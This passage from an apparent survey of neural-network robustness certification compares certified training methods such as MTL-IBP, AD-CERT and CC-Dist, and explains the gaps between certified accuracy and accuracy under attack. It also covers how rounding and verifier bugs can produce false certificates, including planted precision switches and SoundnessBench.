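Shrinking the box can reduce the error more than proportionally. A neuron that is off usually stays off throughout a small box and passes on an interval of width zero, but in a larger box it may become unstable and pass on part of the width. Müller and colleagues prove that doubling the box's width more than doubles the average interval width after a ReLU when negative pre-activations are more common than positive ones, as they found in trained networks.

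The small box can miss the worst input. At ε = 2, an attack that stalls near x = −0.5 leads to a box where the margin is at least 0.3, although the margin at x = 2 is −0.2. This makes SABR's loss unsound as a bound but doesn't affect the certificate's soundness, because a separate verifier checks the whole ball after training.

MTL-IBP, one of three methods from De Palma and colleagues, combines the two losses directly:

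L_MTL = (1 − α)·L(x_adv) + α·L_ver

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives IBP training. For the worked network at ε = 0.4, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.54, close to the attack loss of 0.51.

A much smaller weight α can still add noticeably to the loss in a large network. If IBP's lowest margin bound is −100, L_ver is about 100, and even α = 0.01 adds about 1 to the loss. If α is too small, the trained network is hard to certify even with a complete verifier. A large α makes certification easy but lowers standard accuracy. The best α is larger for a less precise verifier.

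De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if changing one parameter can move it continuously from the attack's loss to L_ver, a definition SABR also meets. Of their other two methods, one mixes the margins and the other mixes the logarithms of the losses. All three of their methods gave state-of-the-art results at the time. The best setting wasn't always the one whose loss was closest to the worst-case loss L*, so accurately estimating the worst case can't fully explain their success.

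*CTBENCH* (2024), a common library and benchmark for certified training, notes that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP attacks over a larger radius than the one to be certified. The library also includes STAPS, which combines SABR's small box with a method that uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks usually have much higher standard accuracy than certifiably trained ones. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher for a student network with the same architecture.

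AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term in the mixed loss:

L_AD = (1 − α)·KL( teacher's probabilities at x ‖ student's probabilities at x_adv ) + α·L_ver

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student takes the altered image as input but is trained to match the teacher's output for the original. The IBP term doesn't involve the teacher, so the teacher's poor bounds don't matter.

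The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target for the gap between class scores. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 90% and another 5%, the student matches it when the two scores differ by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. With an ordinary label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, although their experiments don't isolate this effect.

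On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, standard accuracy kept rising as α decreased from 0.05 towards 0.0005. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents the other method, CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its final probabilities. The matching term combines the student's values under attack with their IBP bounds, using the same weight α that mixes the attack's margins with the IBP bounds.

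Melis and colleagues ran both methods in the same setup on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%, but CC-Dist had the higher standard accuracy, 81.0% against 79.2%. However, De Palma had reported a certified accuracy of 64.6% for CC-Dist, only 0.6 points below AD-CERT's. The teacher was the main remaining difference between the two CC-Dist experiments, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could help CC-Dist in their setup.

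### Present scores, and how far to trust them

Certified training methods have several settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single combination. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that reporting only one can make a method look better merely because its developers chose a different trade-off or tuned it more carefully. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse.

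An automated search with 300 trials per method on each benchmark produced these fronts. The retuned older methods scored much higher than their published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.8%, and its certified accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%. Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual transition from ordinary loss to L_ver, which later work had abandoned.

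The table combines the retuned results with the two distillation methods and the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe for VNN-COMP 2026. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two retuned settings, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The last row is SortNet, which doesn't use ReLU. Its design limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
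|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |
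| Wider MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the standard-width competition network has the highest certified accuracy, about one point above AD-CERT, and higher standard accuracy too. At 8/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks by less than half a point, but SortNet's is 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67%, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT and 28.35% for the better of the two competition networks.

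Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% in 2018, and AD-CERT certifies 3.8 points more. Well-tuned IBP training, with later improvements to its architecture and initial weights, already accounts for 3.3 of those points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, although SABR and MTL-IBP have clearly improved results at smaller ones.

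They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their scores on the test images, which lets the settings fit those images. They followed this practice in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate set of validation images. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Published scores therefore probably overstate how well these methods would do on new images, and differences of a fraction of a point are weak evidence of which method is best.

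### Better training or better verifiers?

The wider network in the competition benchmark has a higher standard accuracy than the narrower one at 2/255, but α,β-CROWN certified 5.8 points fewer of its images. Either network could still be more robust, because 14.33% of the wider network's cases were undecided after 1,000 seconds, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. The true share of robust images is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one.

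No study seems to have measured how much of the field's progress came from training and how much from verifiers, but published scores provide some evidence. Kaulen and colleagues list two results for the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255. An incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and a complete one 63.24%, so almost 12 points depended on branch and bound. A 2021 network trained with IBP alone had a certified accuracy of 52.85%, so MTL-IBP improved on it only when the complete verifier was used.

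A strong verifier would have helped the older kind of network less. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the 2021 IBP network, CROWN certified 53.2% of the images, and attacks failed on only 57.5%. Branch and bound could therefore have added at most 4.3 percentage points. The gain from IBP to MTL-IBP at 2/255 needed both the newer training and the stronger verifier, so it can't be divided between them.

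At 8/255, the choice of verifier makes little difference to certified accuracy. The original MTL-IBP network went from 34.64% with an incomplete verifier to 35.44% with a complete one. In the competition benchmark, only 1.34% of the standard-width network's cases timed out, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy to at most 36.8%, and any larger gain would require a different network.

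Evaluating certified training with complete verification also takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged. They recommend that researchers train networks for fast verification rather than use longer time limits to certify a few more images.

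## What does a certified radius say about accuracy under attack?

The network with the highest certified accuracy often does not have the highest accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the AD-CERT student that Melis and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and an accuracy of 36.7% under AutoAttack. Its adversarially trained teacher reaches 42.0% under the same attack, although α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the first ten images robust. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network, so results from different papers are easier to compare.

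These figures are the lower and upper bounds on the share of images that really are robust:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The inequality holds only if the network, the test images, the norm and ε are the same throughout. Lai and colleagues list BRONet-L with a certified accuracy of 70.6% and an accuracy under attack of 21.0%. These figures don't contradict the inequality, because the certificate is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and the attack used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

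The two ends of the range are less than one percentage point apart for the AD-CERT student but up to 42 points apart for its teacher. To compare the two networks, we need a rough estimate of where the teacher's true accuracy under attack lies in that range.

### What fills the gap?

An image falls in the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack if the network classifies it correctly but the attack and the proof both fail. The network may be robust on that image, with a bound too loose to prove it, or there may be an adversarial example that the attack was too weak to find.

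When CROWN can't certify an input and an attack finds no adversarial example, the input may or may not be robust. Both cases can occur in the worked network, whose true radius is 1.6. At ε = 1, no attack can succeed, but CROWN can't certify the original input because its certified radius is only 0.80. At ε = 2, there are adversarial inputs to the right of 1.6, but a PGD attack that steps left from zero stalls on the flat stretch and misses them. An exact solver would prove the smaller ball safe and find an adversarial input, such as x = 2, in the larger one.

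Exact solvers often run out of time, however. A timeout leaves an image unclassified, and it could belong on either side.

Salman and colleagues ran PGD, the triangle program and an exact solver on the same small MNIST networks. The differences between the three methods' error rates divide the gap into its parts. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ balls, in percentage points of the test set.

| Training, hidden layers and ε | Whole gap | Attack missed an adversarial example | Exact solver undecided | Bound too loose |
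|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, 2 layers, 0.03 | 5.87 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 4.26 |
| PGD examples, 2 layers, 0.05 | 17.23 | 0.05 | 5.27 | 11.91 |
| PGD examples, 1 layer, 0.1 | 48.63 | 2.85 | 16.45 | 29.33 |
| Ordinary, 2 layers, 0.05 | 44.58 | 0.00 | 40.67 | 3.91 |
| Wong–Kolter, 2 layers, 0.2 | 3.65 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Wong–Kolter, 2 layers, 0.3 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

On the adversarially trained networks in the first three rows, true robust accuracy is closer to the PGD figure than to the certified one, even if every undecided image is vulnerable. In the third row, for instance, it is at most 19.3 points below the PGD figure and at least 29.3 points above the certified one.

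In the fourth row, the solver left two-fifths of the test set undecided, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 6% and 47%.

In the last two rows, by contrast, most of the gap consisted of adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Training on the Wong–Kolter bound had made these networks easy enough for the exact solver to finish every image. At a smaller radius of 0.1, most of the gap on the same kind of network came from the looseness of the bound (2.79 of 3.85 points). A loose certificate therefore doesn't always account for most of the gap, though the gaps on these networks are small in absolute terms.

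These networks are tiny by present standards, and both attacks and verifiers have improved since 2019. AutoAttack would probably find some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. Verifiers that split the problem into cases would prove robustness for many of the images that the triangle program could not. A loose bound usually makes such a verifier time out.

Distance measurements are consistent with the first three rows. In Weng and colleagues' Reluplex comparison, the best attack came much closer to the true minimum distance than Fast-Lin did. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) also used exact verification in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to check whether adversarial training works. They proved that it increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a factor of 4.2 on the inputs they tested, so the improvement on those inputs was not an artefact of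 weak attacks.

No such check exists for the larger networks in use today. Exact solvers can finish only on networks that are small or unusually easy to verify, so we can't assume that attacks miss only a point or two on larger ones.

### Does a larger radius mean better survival?

If two verifiers give different radii for the same network, the larger radius doesn't mean the network is more accurate under attack. On the two-layer MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues tested, with the runner-up class as the target, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0226 and CROWN certified 0.0247. The attack needed an average change of 0.0856, which can't depend on the verifier because the weights are the same. In the Euclidean tests described earlier, changing the verification method raised one CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy from 0.5% to 42%, while its accuracy under PGD stayed at 53%.

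The better verifier narrows the possible range for the share of robust test images without changing the network's robustness. For that CIFAR-10 network, the share could previously have been almost anything up to 53%, and it is now known to be at least 42%.

Within one network, a certified radius does give some information about which changes are harder to make. Zhang and colleagues measured the radius and the attack distance for three targets: the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class. Both averages rose in that order on the two-layer and four-layer MNIST networks and on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. But the certified radius reflected less and less of the difference as networks became deeper:

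| Network (ℓ∞) | Rise in CROWN's radius, runner-up to least likely | Rise in attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 71% | 102% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 27% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 21% | 226% |

These are averages over about 100 images, and they don't show how well the radius would rank individual images.

Comparisons between networks are more treacherous. The next table takes the runner-up results for three MNIST networks, each with 1,024 neurons per layer.

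| Layers | CROWN, ℓ∞ | Attack, ℓ∞ | CROWN, ℓ2 | Attack, ℓ2 | CROWN, ℓ1 | Attack, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0247 | 0.0856 | 0.501 | 1.187 | 3.02 | 9.53 |
| 3 | 0.0211 | 0.1037 | 0.413 | 1.351 | 2.39 | 10.16 |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 0.0864 | 0.196 | 1.242 | 1.58 | 10.08 |

In every norm, the two-layer network has both the largest certified radius and the smallest attack distance. Its ℓ∞ radius from CROWN is almost three times that of the four-layer network, but the attacks show it to be very slightly less robust. CROWN probably ranks it higher because CROWN's bounds are looser on deeper networks, so someone choosing a model by certified radius would pick the two-layer network for a reason that has little to do with how well it resists attacks.

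### When the ranking flips

Certified training can produce the same reversal, as Melis and colleagues found when they ran AutoAttack on their AD-CERT and CC-Dist networks.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | AD-CERT, certified | AD-CERT, AutoAttack | CC-Dist, certified | CC-Dist, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 68.38% | 59.80% | 69.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 36.46% | 34.55% | 35.69% |
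| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 30.68% | 23.57% | 32.66% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy in all three rows, but CC-Dist has higher accuracy under attack in two of them. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, true robust accuracy lies between 65.2% and 68.4% for AD-CERT and between 59.8% and 70.0% for CC-Dist, so either network could be more robust. At 8/255 the two ranges overlap by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so AD-CERT is very probably more robust on those test images.

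Such a comparison is conclusive only when one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. For example, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of AD-CERT's teacher to 93.83%, while α,β-CROWN certified 93.98% for the student. The student is therefore more robust on this test set, and no future attack can change that. The margin is only about 15 images out of 10,000, though, so a different set of digits might reverse the result.

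Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also move in opposite directions when only one setting changes. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the IBP term on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising after certified accuracy had begun to fall. Anyone who tunes the weight for certified accuracy will therefore stop before accuracy under attack peaks.

They also trained students by adversarial distillation alone, with no IBP term. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that student had 73.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 68.4% for AD-CERT. The gap roughly indicates how much accuracy under attack is lost by training for certifiability here, though some of it may come from other differences in training. A student trained to copy the teacher's answers on unaltered images had the highest standard accuracy of the group, 89.9%, but only 30.7% under AutoAttack.

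### Certified training against adversarial training

A buyer deploying one network usually chooses between a certifiably trained network and an adversarially trained one. Melis and colleagues' teacher and student networks share an architecture, so they allow a fairly clean comparison.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
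|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as roughly zero, but certifying none of ten images would be consistent with a true certified accuracy of up to about 26%.

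On MNIST, the certificates come with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack. The teacher is still the more robust network there if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on less than 5.3% of the test images, and the student is certainly more robust if AutoAttack missed them on more than 6.2%. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the exact solver found adversarial examples that PGD had missed on at most 2.9% of the images, and AutoAttack is stronger than plain PGD. But I would hesitate to apply that MNIST figure to CIFAR-10, particularly because the exact solver left so many images undecided on the adversarially trained networks.

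Results on seven-layer convolutional networks also understate the accuracy that adversarial training can reach. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, used three adversarial methods to train ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. The trained networks had a standard accuracy of 82% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and classified 49% to 53% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Scores are much higher on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% with a very large network and a lot of synthetic training data. The highest certified accuracy at this radius in the previous section's comparison was SortNet's 40.4%.

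At 8/255, adversarial training leads by more than 30 points if we accept AutoAttack's figures. Part of that lead comes from scale and data, which certified networks can also use. When Lai and colleagues added four million synthetic images to the training data for their ℓ2 network, certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 rose from 42.5% to 54.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2%.

The gap grows with the radius in these orthogonal networks. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized version with a standard accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10.

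| ℓ2 radius | Certified | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

These networks were trained without adversarial examples, yet they resist attacks well. The certificate assumes that the scores could change at the maximum rate, in the worst direction, all the way from the image to the edge of the ball. The actual scores may change more slowly, and the error from this assumption grows in proportion to the distance. Loose certificates therefore seem likely to explain much of the gap at 108/255, but nobody has run an exact solver on these networks to check.

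### What does the certificate leave out?

All of these comparisons restrict the attacker to the ball that the certificate covers, but a real attacker has no reason to stay inside it.

An attack bounded in a different norm can fall outside the certified region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ change of ε can have a Euclidean length of up to √3072·ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 1.9/255, and covering 8/255 in ℓ∞ would take an ℓ2 radius of 443/255. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, in turn, guarantees no more than 8/255 in ℓ2.

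The results of attacks on BRONet-L are consistent with this arithmetic. Under attack at 2/255 in ℓ∞, its accuracy was 68.8%, slightly above the 65.8% and 65.9% that Lai and colleagues quote for SABR and STAPS, two networks trained specifically for that radius. At 8/255 its accuracy dropped to 21.0%, compared with about 35% for networks trained at that radius. The figures for the other networks come from earlier papers, which may not have used the same attack.

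Ordinary transformations of an image can change its pixel values by much more than any certified radius. If a white digit on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along its edge go from black to white. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is an ℓ∞ change of nearly 1, about ten times the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. Rotations have a similar effect, so Singh and colleagues needed a separate proof for them.

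Certified accuracy is also an average over a particular test set. If a verifier certifies 42% of 200 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A new input has no guarantee until someone runs the verifier on it, and certified radii vary considerably between inputs.

Jung and Szyller designed an experiment to bring out the weak cases that averages hide. They picked training images that seemed easy to attack, using an estimate of the lowest margin in the ball:

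m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

Here m is the margin between the true class and the runner-up. The formula has the same form as the last step of CROWN, but it uses the network's slope at a single point instead of a proven linear bound, so it gives only an estimate. They then gave each selected image the runner-up's label and trained the network on the altered data. Canaries are the images for which the network learned the wrong label. The audit tries to restore each canary's original label with a small perturbation.

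A ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples, with 1% of the training images relabelled as canaries, looked normal by the usual measures. Attacks at 8/255 changed its answer on 36.8% of the test images it had classified correctly. On the canaries, the same attacks restored the original label 91.1% of the time, and attacks at half that radius did so 61.1% of the time. With TRADES, another adversarial training method, attacks succeeded on a similar share of ordinary images (38.7%) but on only 64.3% of canaries. Two defences with similar average robustness can therefore differ considerably on their weakest inputs.

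The audit gave a similar result for a CROWN-IBP network. The average certified radius was 0.0459 on ordinary images and 0.0090 on canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. No attack succeeded inside a positive certified radius, as expected if the certificates are valid. Since the canaries are mislabelled on purpose, these results don't show how common such weak spots are in ordinary data. The network's standard accuracy was also only about 35%.

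### A certificate for the wrong answer

The canaries with a positive radius have another odd property. Their certificates are mathematically correct, and what they protect is the wrong label.

Certified accuracy excludes test images that the network misclassifies, even when their predictions are certified. In use, nobody has the correct label to compare with, and the proof does not show whether the prediction is correct.

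Suppose an attacker moves the worked network's input from x = 0 to x = 3. This is beyond the true radius of 1.6, so the original certificate does not apply. The margin at x = 3 is 0.3 + 3.5 − 4.5 = −0.7, and the network gives the wrong answer. Both neurons are on throughout any ball around x = 3 that stays above x = 1.6, so CROWN's bound is exact there and it certifies the wrong answer for every radius below 1.4. The correct answer at x = 0 has a CROWN radius of 0.80. A user who took a larger radius to mean a more trustworthy answer would therefore trust the attacked input more than the original.

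Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used an attack of this kind on image classifiers in *Breaking Certified Defenses*. Their "Shadow Attack" makes changes that are large in ℓp norm but look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour and brightness. It searches for an altered image that the network mislabels and that also gets a strong certificate. It worked against randomized smoothing and networks trained with CROWN-IBP. The certificates remain true, since each one describes the ball around the altered image, but the attack rules out using the presence of a certificate to detect tampering.

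### Are ℓp certificates worth having?

One argument against certificates is that they cover small changes to every pixel, which are easy to describe mathematically, while someone trying to get a picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it or take another picture. A proof about 8/255 in ℓ∞ doesn't protect against any of these. Obtaining one also lowered accuracy on unattacked data by 20 points in Melis and colleagues' comparison at that radius. On adversarially trained networks that exact solvers could check, attacks estimated the true robustness more closely than certificates did. On this view, a good attack gives a more useful estimate of robustness with far less computation, and leaves the choice of training method open.

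A supporter of certification can answer that estimates from attacks have a poor record. The measured accuracy of the ensemble defence in the first section collapsed once its evaluators adapted the attack to it. Adapting the attack can't lower a certified accuracy of 35.8%, provided the verifier is sound. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate for a particular input, whereas a claim of 90% accuracy under attack allows for failures, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute it.

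The objection about realistic attackers is also weaker than it looks. If a network changes its answer when every pixel moves by one grey level, it can't be robust to any larger set of changes that includes that one. Robustness in a small ball is therefore necessary, though far from sufficient. In some applications, the ball is also close to the real specification. For example, if a controller reads a few sensors, each with a known maximum error, the possible readings fill a box of the kind that an ℓ∞ certificate covers. The neural controllers that α,β-CROWN verifies are closer to this situation than image classifiers are.

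How much the certificate is worth also depends on how often attacks occur and on which numbers one is prepared to trust. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the images and leaves the rest alone. Using the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, and taking AutoAttack's figures as the truth, the expected accuracies are

teacher: 73.55(1 − q) + 41.99q

student: 53.69(1 − q) + 36.69q

The teacher is better for every q. If only proven accuracy counts, 41.99 becomes zero and 36.69 becomes 35.84, and the student has the higher guaranteed accuracy once q exceeds 36%. At 2/255, where the student loses less standard accuracy, the threshold is 13% by the same calculation.

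Most image classifiers probably face attacks on far fewer than 13% of their inputs, so the adversarially trained network looks like the better choice for them, even to a fairly cautious user. The balance changes if a single failure would do serious harm, because average accuracy is then the wrong thing to maximise. It also changes on tasks like MNIST, where the student loses very little accuracy. Salman and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 when they noted that how much a loose bound matters depends on how tight a bound the application needs.

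## Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be false even though the theorem behind it is true. CROWN's formulas bound the margin of a network that computes with real numbers, but the verifier that evaluates them and the software that runs the network both use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. Rounding or ordinary bugs can make the verifier compute an incorrect bound. Rounding can also make the network in use compute something slightly different from the network in the theorem.

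### A proof undone by rounding

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring values are about 0.00000024 apart.

The worked network has the margin g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x), and branch and bound proves that it is positive in every ball of radius below 1.6. Now let x be the largest single-precision number below 1.6, which is about 1.5999999. The true margin there is about 0.00000005. A program that works from left to right in single precision gets

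0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) = 2.3999999 and 1.5·ReLU(x) = 2.3999999

These two stored numbers are identical, so the computed margin is exactly zero, the two classes are tied, and the proved property does not hold for this program. If the program instead subtracts 1.5·ReLU(x) from ReLU(x + 0.5) and then adds 0.3, the computed margin is 0.00000006 and the property holds.

The order of addition can affect the result because the program rounds after each step. Real networks add thousands of terms, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next.

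### Searching for false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in trained networks. They tested small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial mixed-integer solver. They darkened each of 64 test images until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, which brought the lowest margin in the ball close to zero. Then they took the worst input the verifier found and randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002, without leaving the ball.

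They tried this on 64 images with five different convolution routines, for a total of 320 combinations. In 82 of them, the network misclassified an input even though MIPVerify had certified that it wouldn't. The worst routine was Winograd convolution, which is fast but has larger rounding errors. With it, the certificates were false for half of the images.

CROWN avoided wrong certificates here because its bound is loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because the bound turns negative well before the true margin gets close to zero. A loose bound doesn't prevent wrong certificates if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network whose answer depended on a score difference of about 0.0000001. CROWN certified the network, but they found adversarial inputs with all five routines.

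Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to cause numerical errors inside the verifier's solver. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the attack fooled MIPVerify and two other verifiers, but not DeepPoly or the double-precision versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

Their own attack works on those as well, because it exploits the gap between the theorem and the deployed network. It relies on sums such as

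16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A neuron that computes this sum can detect the precision and switch the rest of the network between normal and malicious behaviour. Szász and colleagues added such a switch to an MNIST classifier. Its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

Another of their switches detected the order of addition. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network with this switch had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

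Ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, all missed the precision switch and the hardest of three order switches in tests on the first 100 MNIST test images. None of the eight hardware and software settings tested activated that hardest switch, although at least one order of addition would.

In these experiments an attacker picks the input or the weights, so they don't show how often certificates fail on ordinary test images. When people certify their own networks, certificates are mostly at risk of being wrong when the margin is close to zero. A customer certifying an untrusted supplier's network faces a more serious problem, because the supplier can hide almost any behaviour behind a switch of this kind.

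### Remedies and their costs

The standard protection against rounding errors in the verifier is outward rounding. At each step, the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the final interval always contains the true real-number result. This makes every interval slightly wider and adds computation to each operation. DeepPoly rounds outward, but Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that most certification methods ignored rounding. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, say it maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. They don't make the same claim for the GPU, which they use for larger networks.

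Outward rounding protects the theorem but may not cover the deployed network. Consider the sum

1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

Adding the terms from left to right in single precision gives exactly 2, without rounding, so the verifier's interval contains only 2. A deployed program that adds 1 and 16,777,216 first rounds the result to 16,777,216. It then rounds away the second 1 in the same way and ends with 0, which is outside the interval.

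Computing the bound with more digits wouldn't help, because the deployed program would still return 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result of a sum if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rule as the deployed program. The certificate then applies only to that setup, so a new graphics card or a different batch size could invalidate it. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect this is NP-hard, and they proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order.

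A safety margin takes much less work. The verifier can prove robustness for a slightly larger ball than the one it reports, or accept a bound only if it exceeds some small threshold. In the worked network, a threshold of 0.000001 would reduce the certified radius from 1.6 to 1.599998. This is probably enough for a network with ordinary weights, but it is not guaranteed. For example, multiplying every score by ten million doesn't change the classifications, but it turns a rounding error of 0.0000001 into an error of 1.

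Quantised networks avoid the problem by using coarser numbers. If every neuron's output is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. When s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum on any machine. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. However, developers have to train and run the network in this restricted arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard pointed out that researchers had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

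### Problems with known answers

Bugs are a separate risk, and comparing verifiers doesn't always reveal them. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of problems on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but the organisers later traced the result to a fault in how Marabou used an external solver.

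Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with planted adversarial examples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point in the ε-ball and a wrong label for it, then trained the network with two goals. The first was to make the network give the planted point the wrong label by only a small margin, since a large margin would make the point easier to find. The second was to remove, through adversarial training, the counterexamples that attacks could find. These goals conflict, because each new round of adversarial training can undo the effect of earlier ones, so the team trained on attacks from several recent rounds at once.

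The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that a stronger attack, run after training, failed to find. They are mixed with ordinary problems so that developers can't assume the answer. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the 206 has a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. A verifier that passes may still have bugs that these networks don't trigger.

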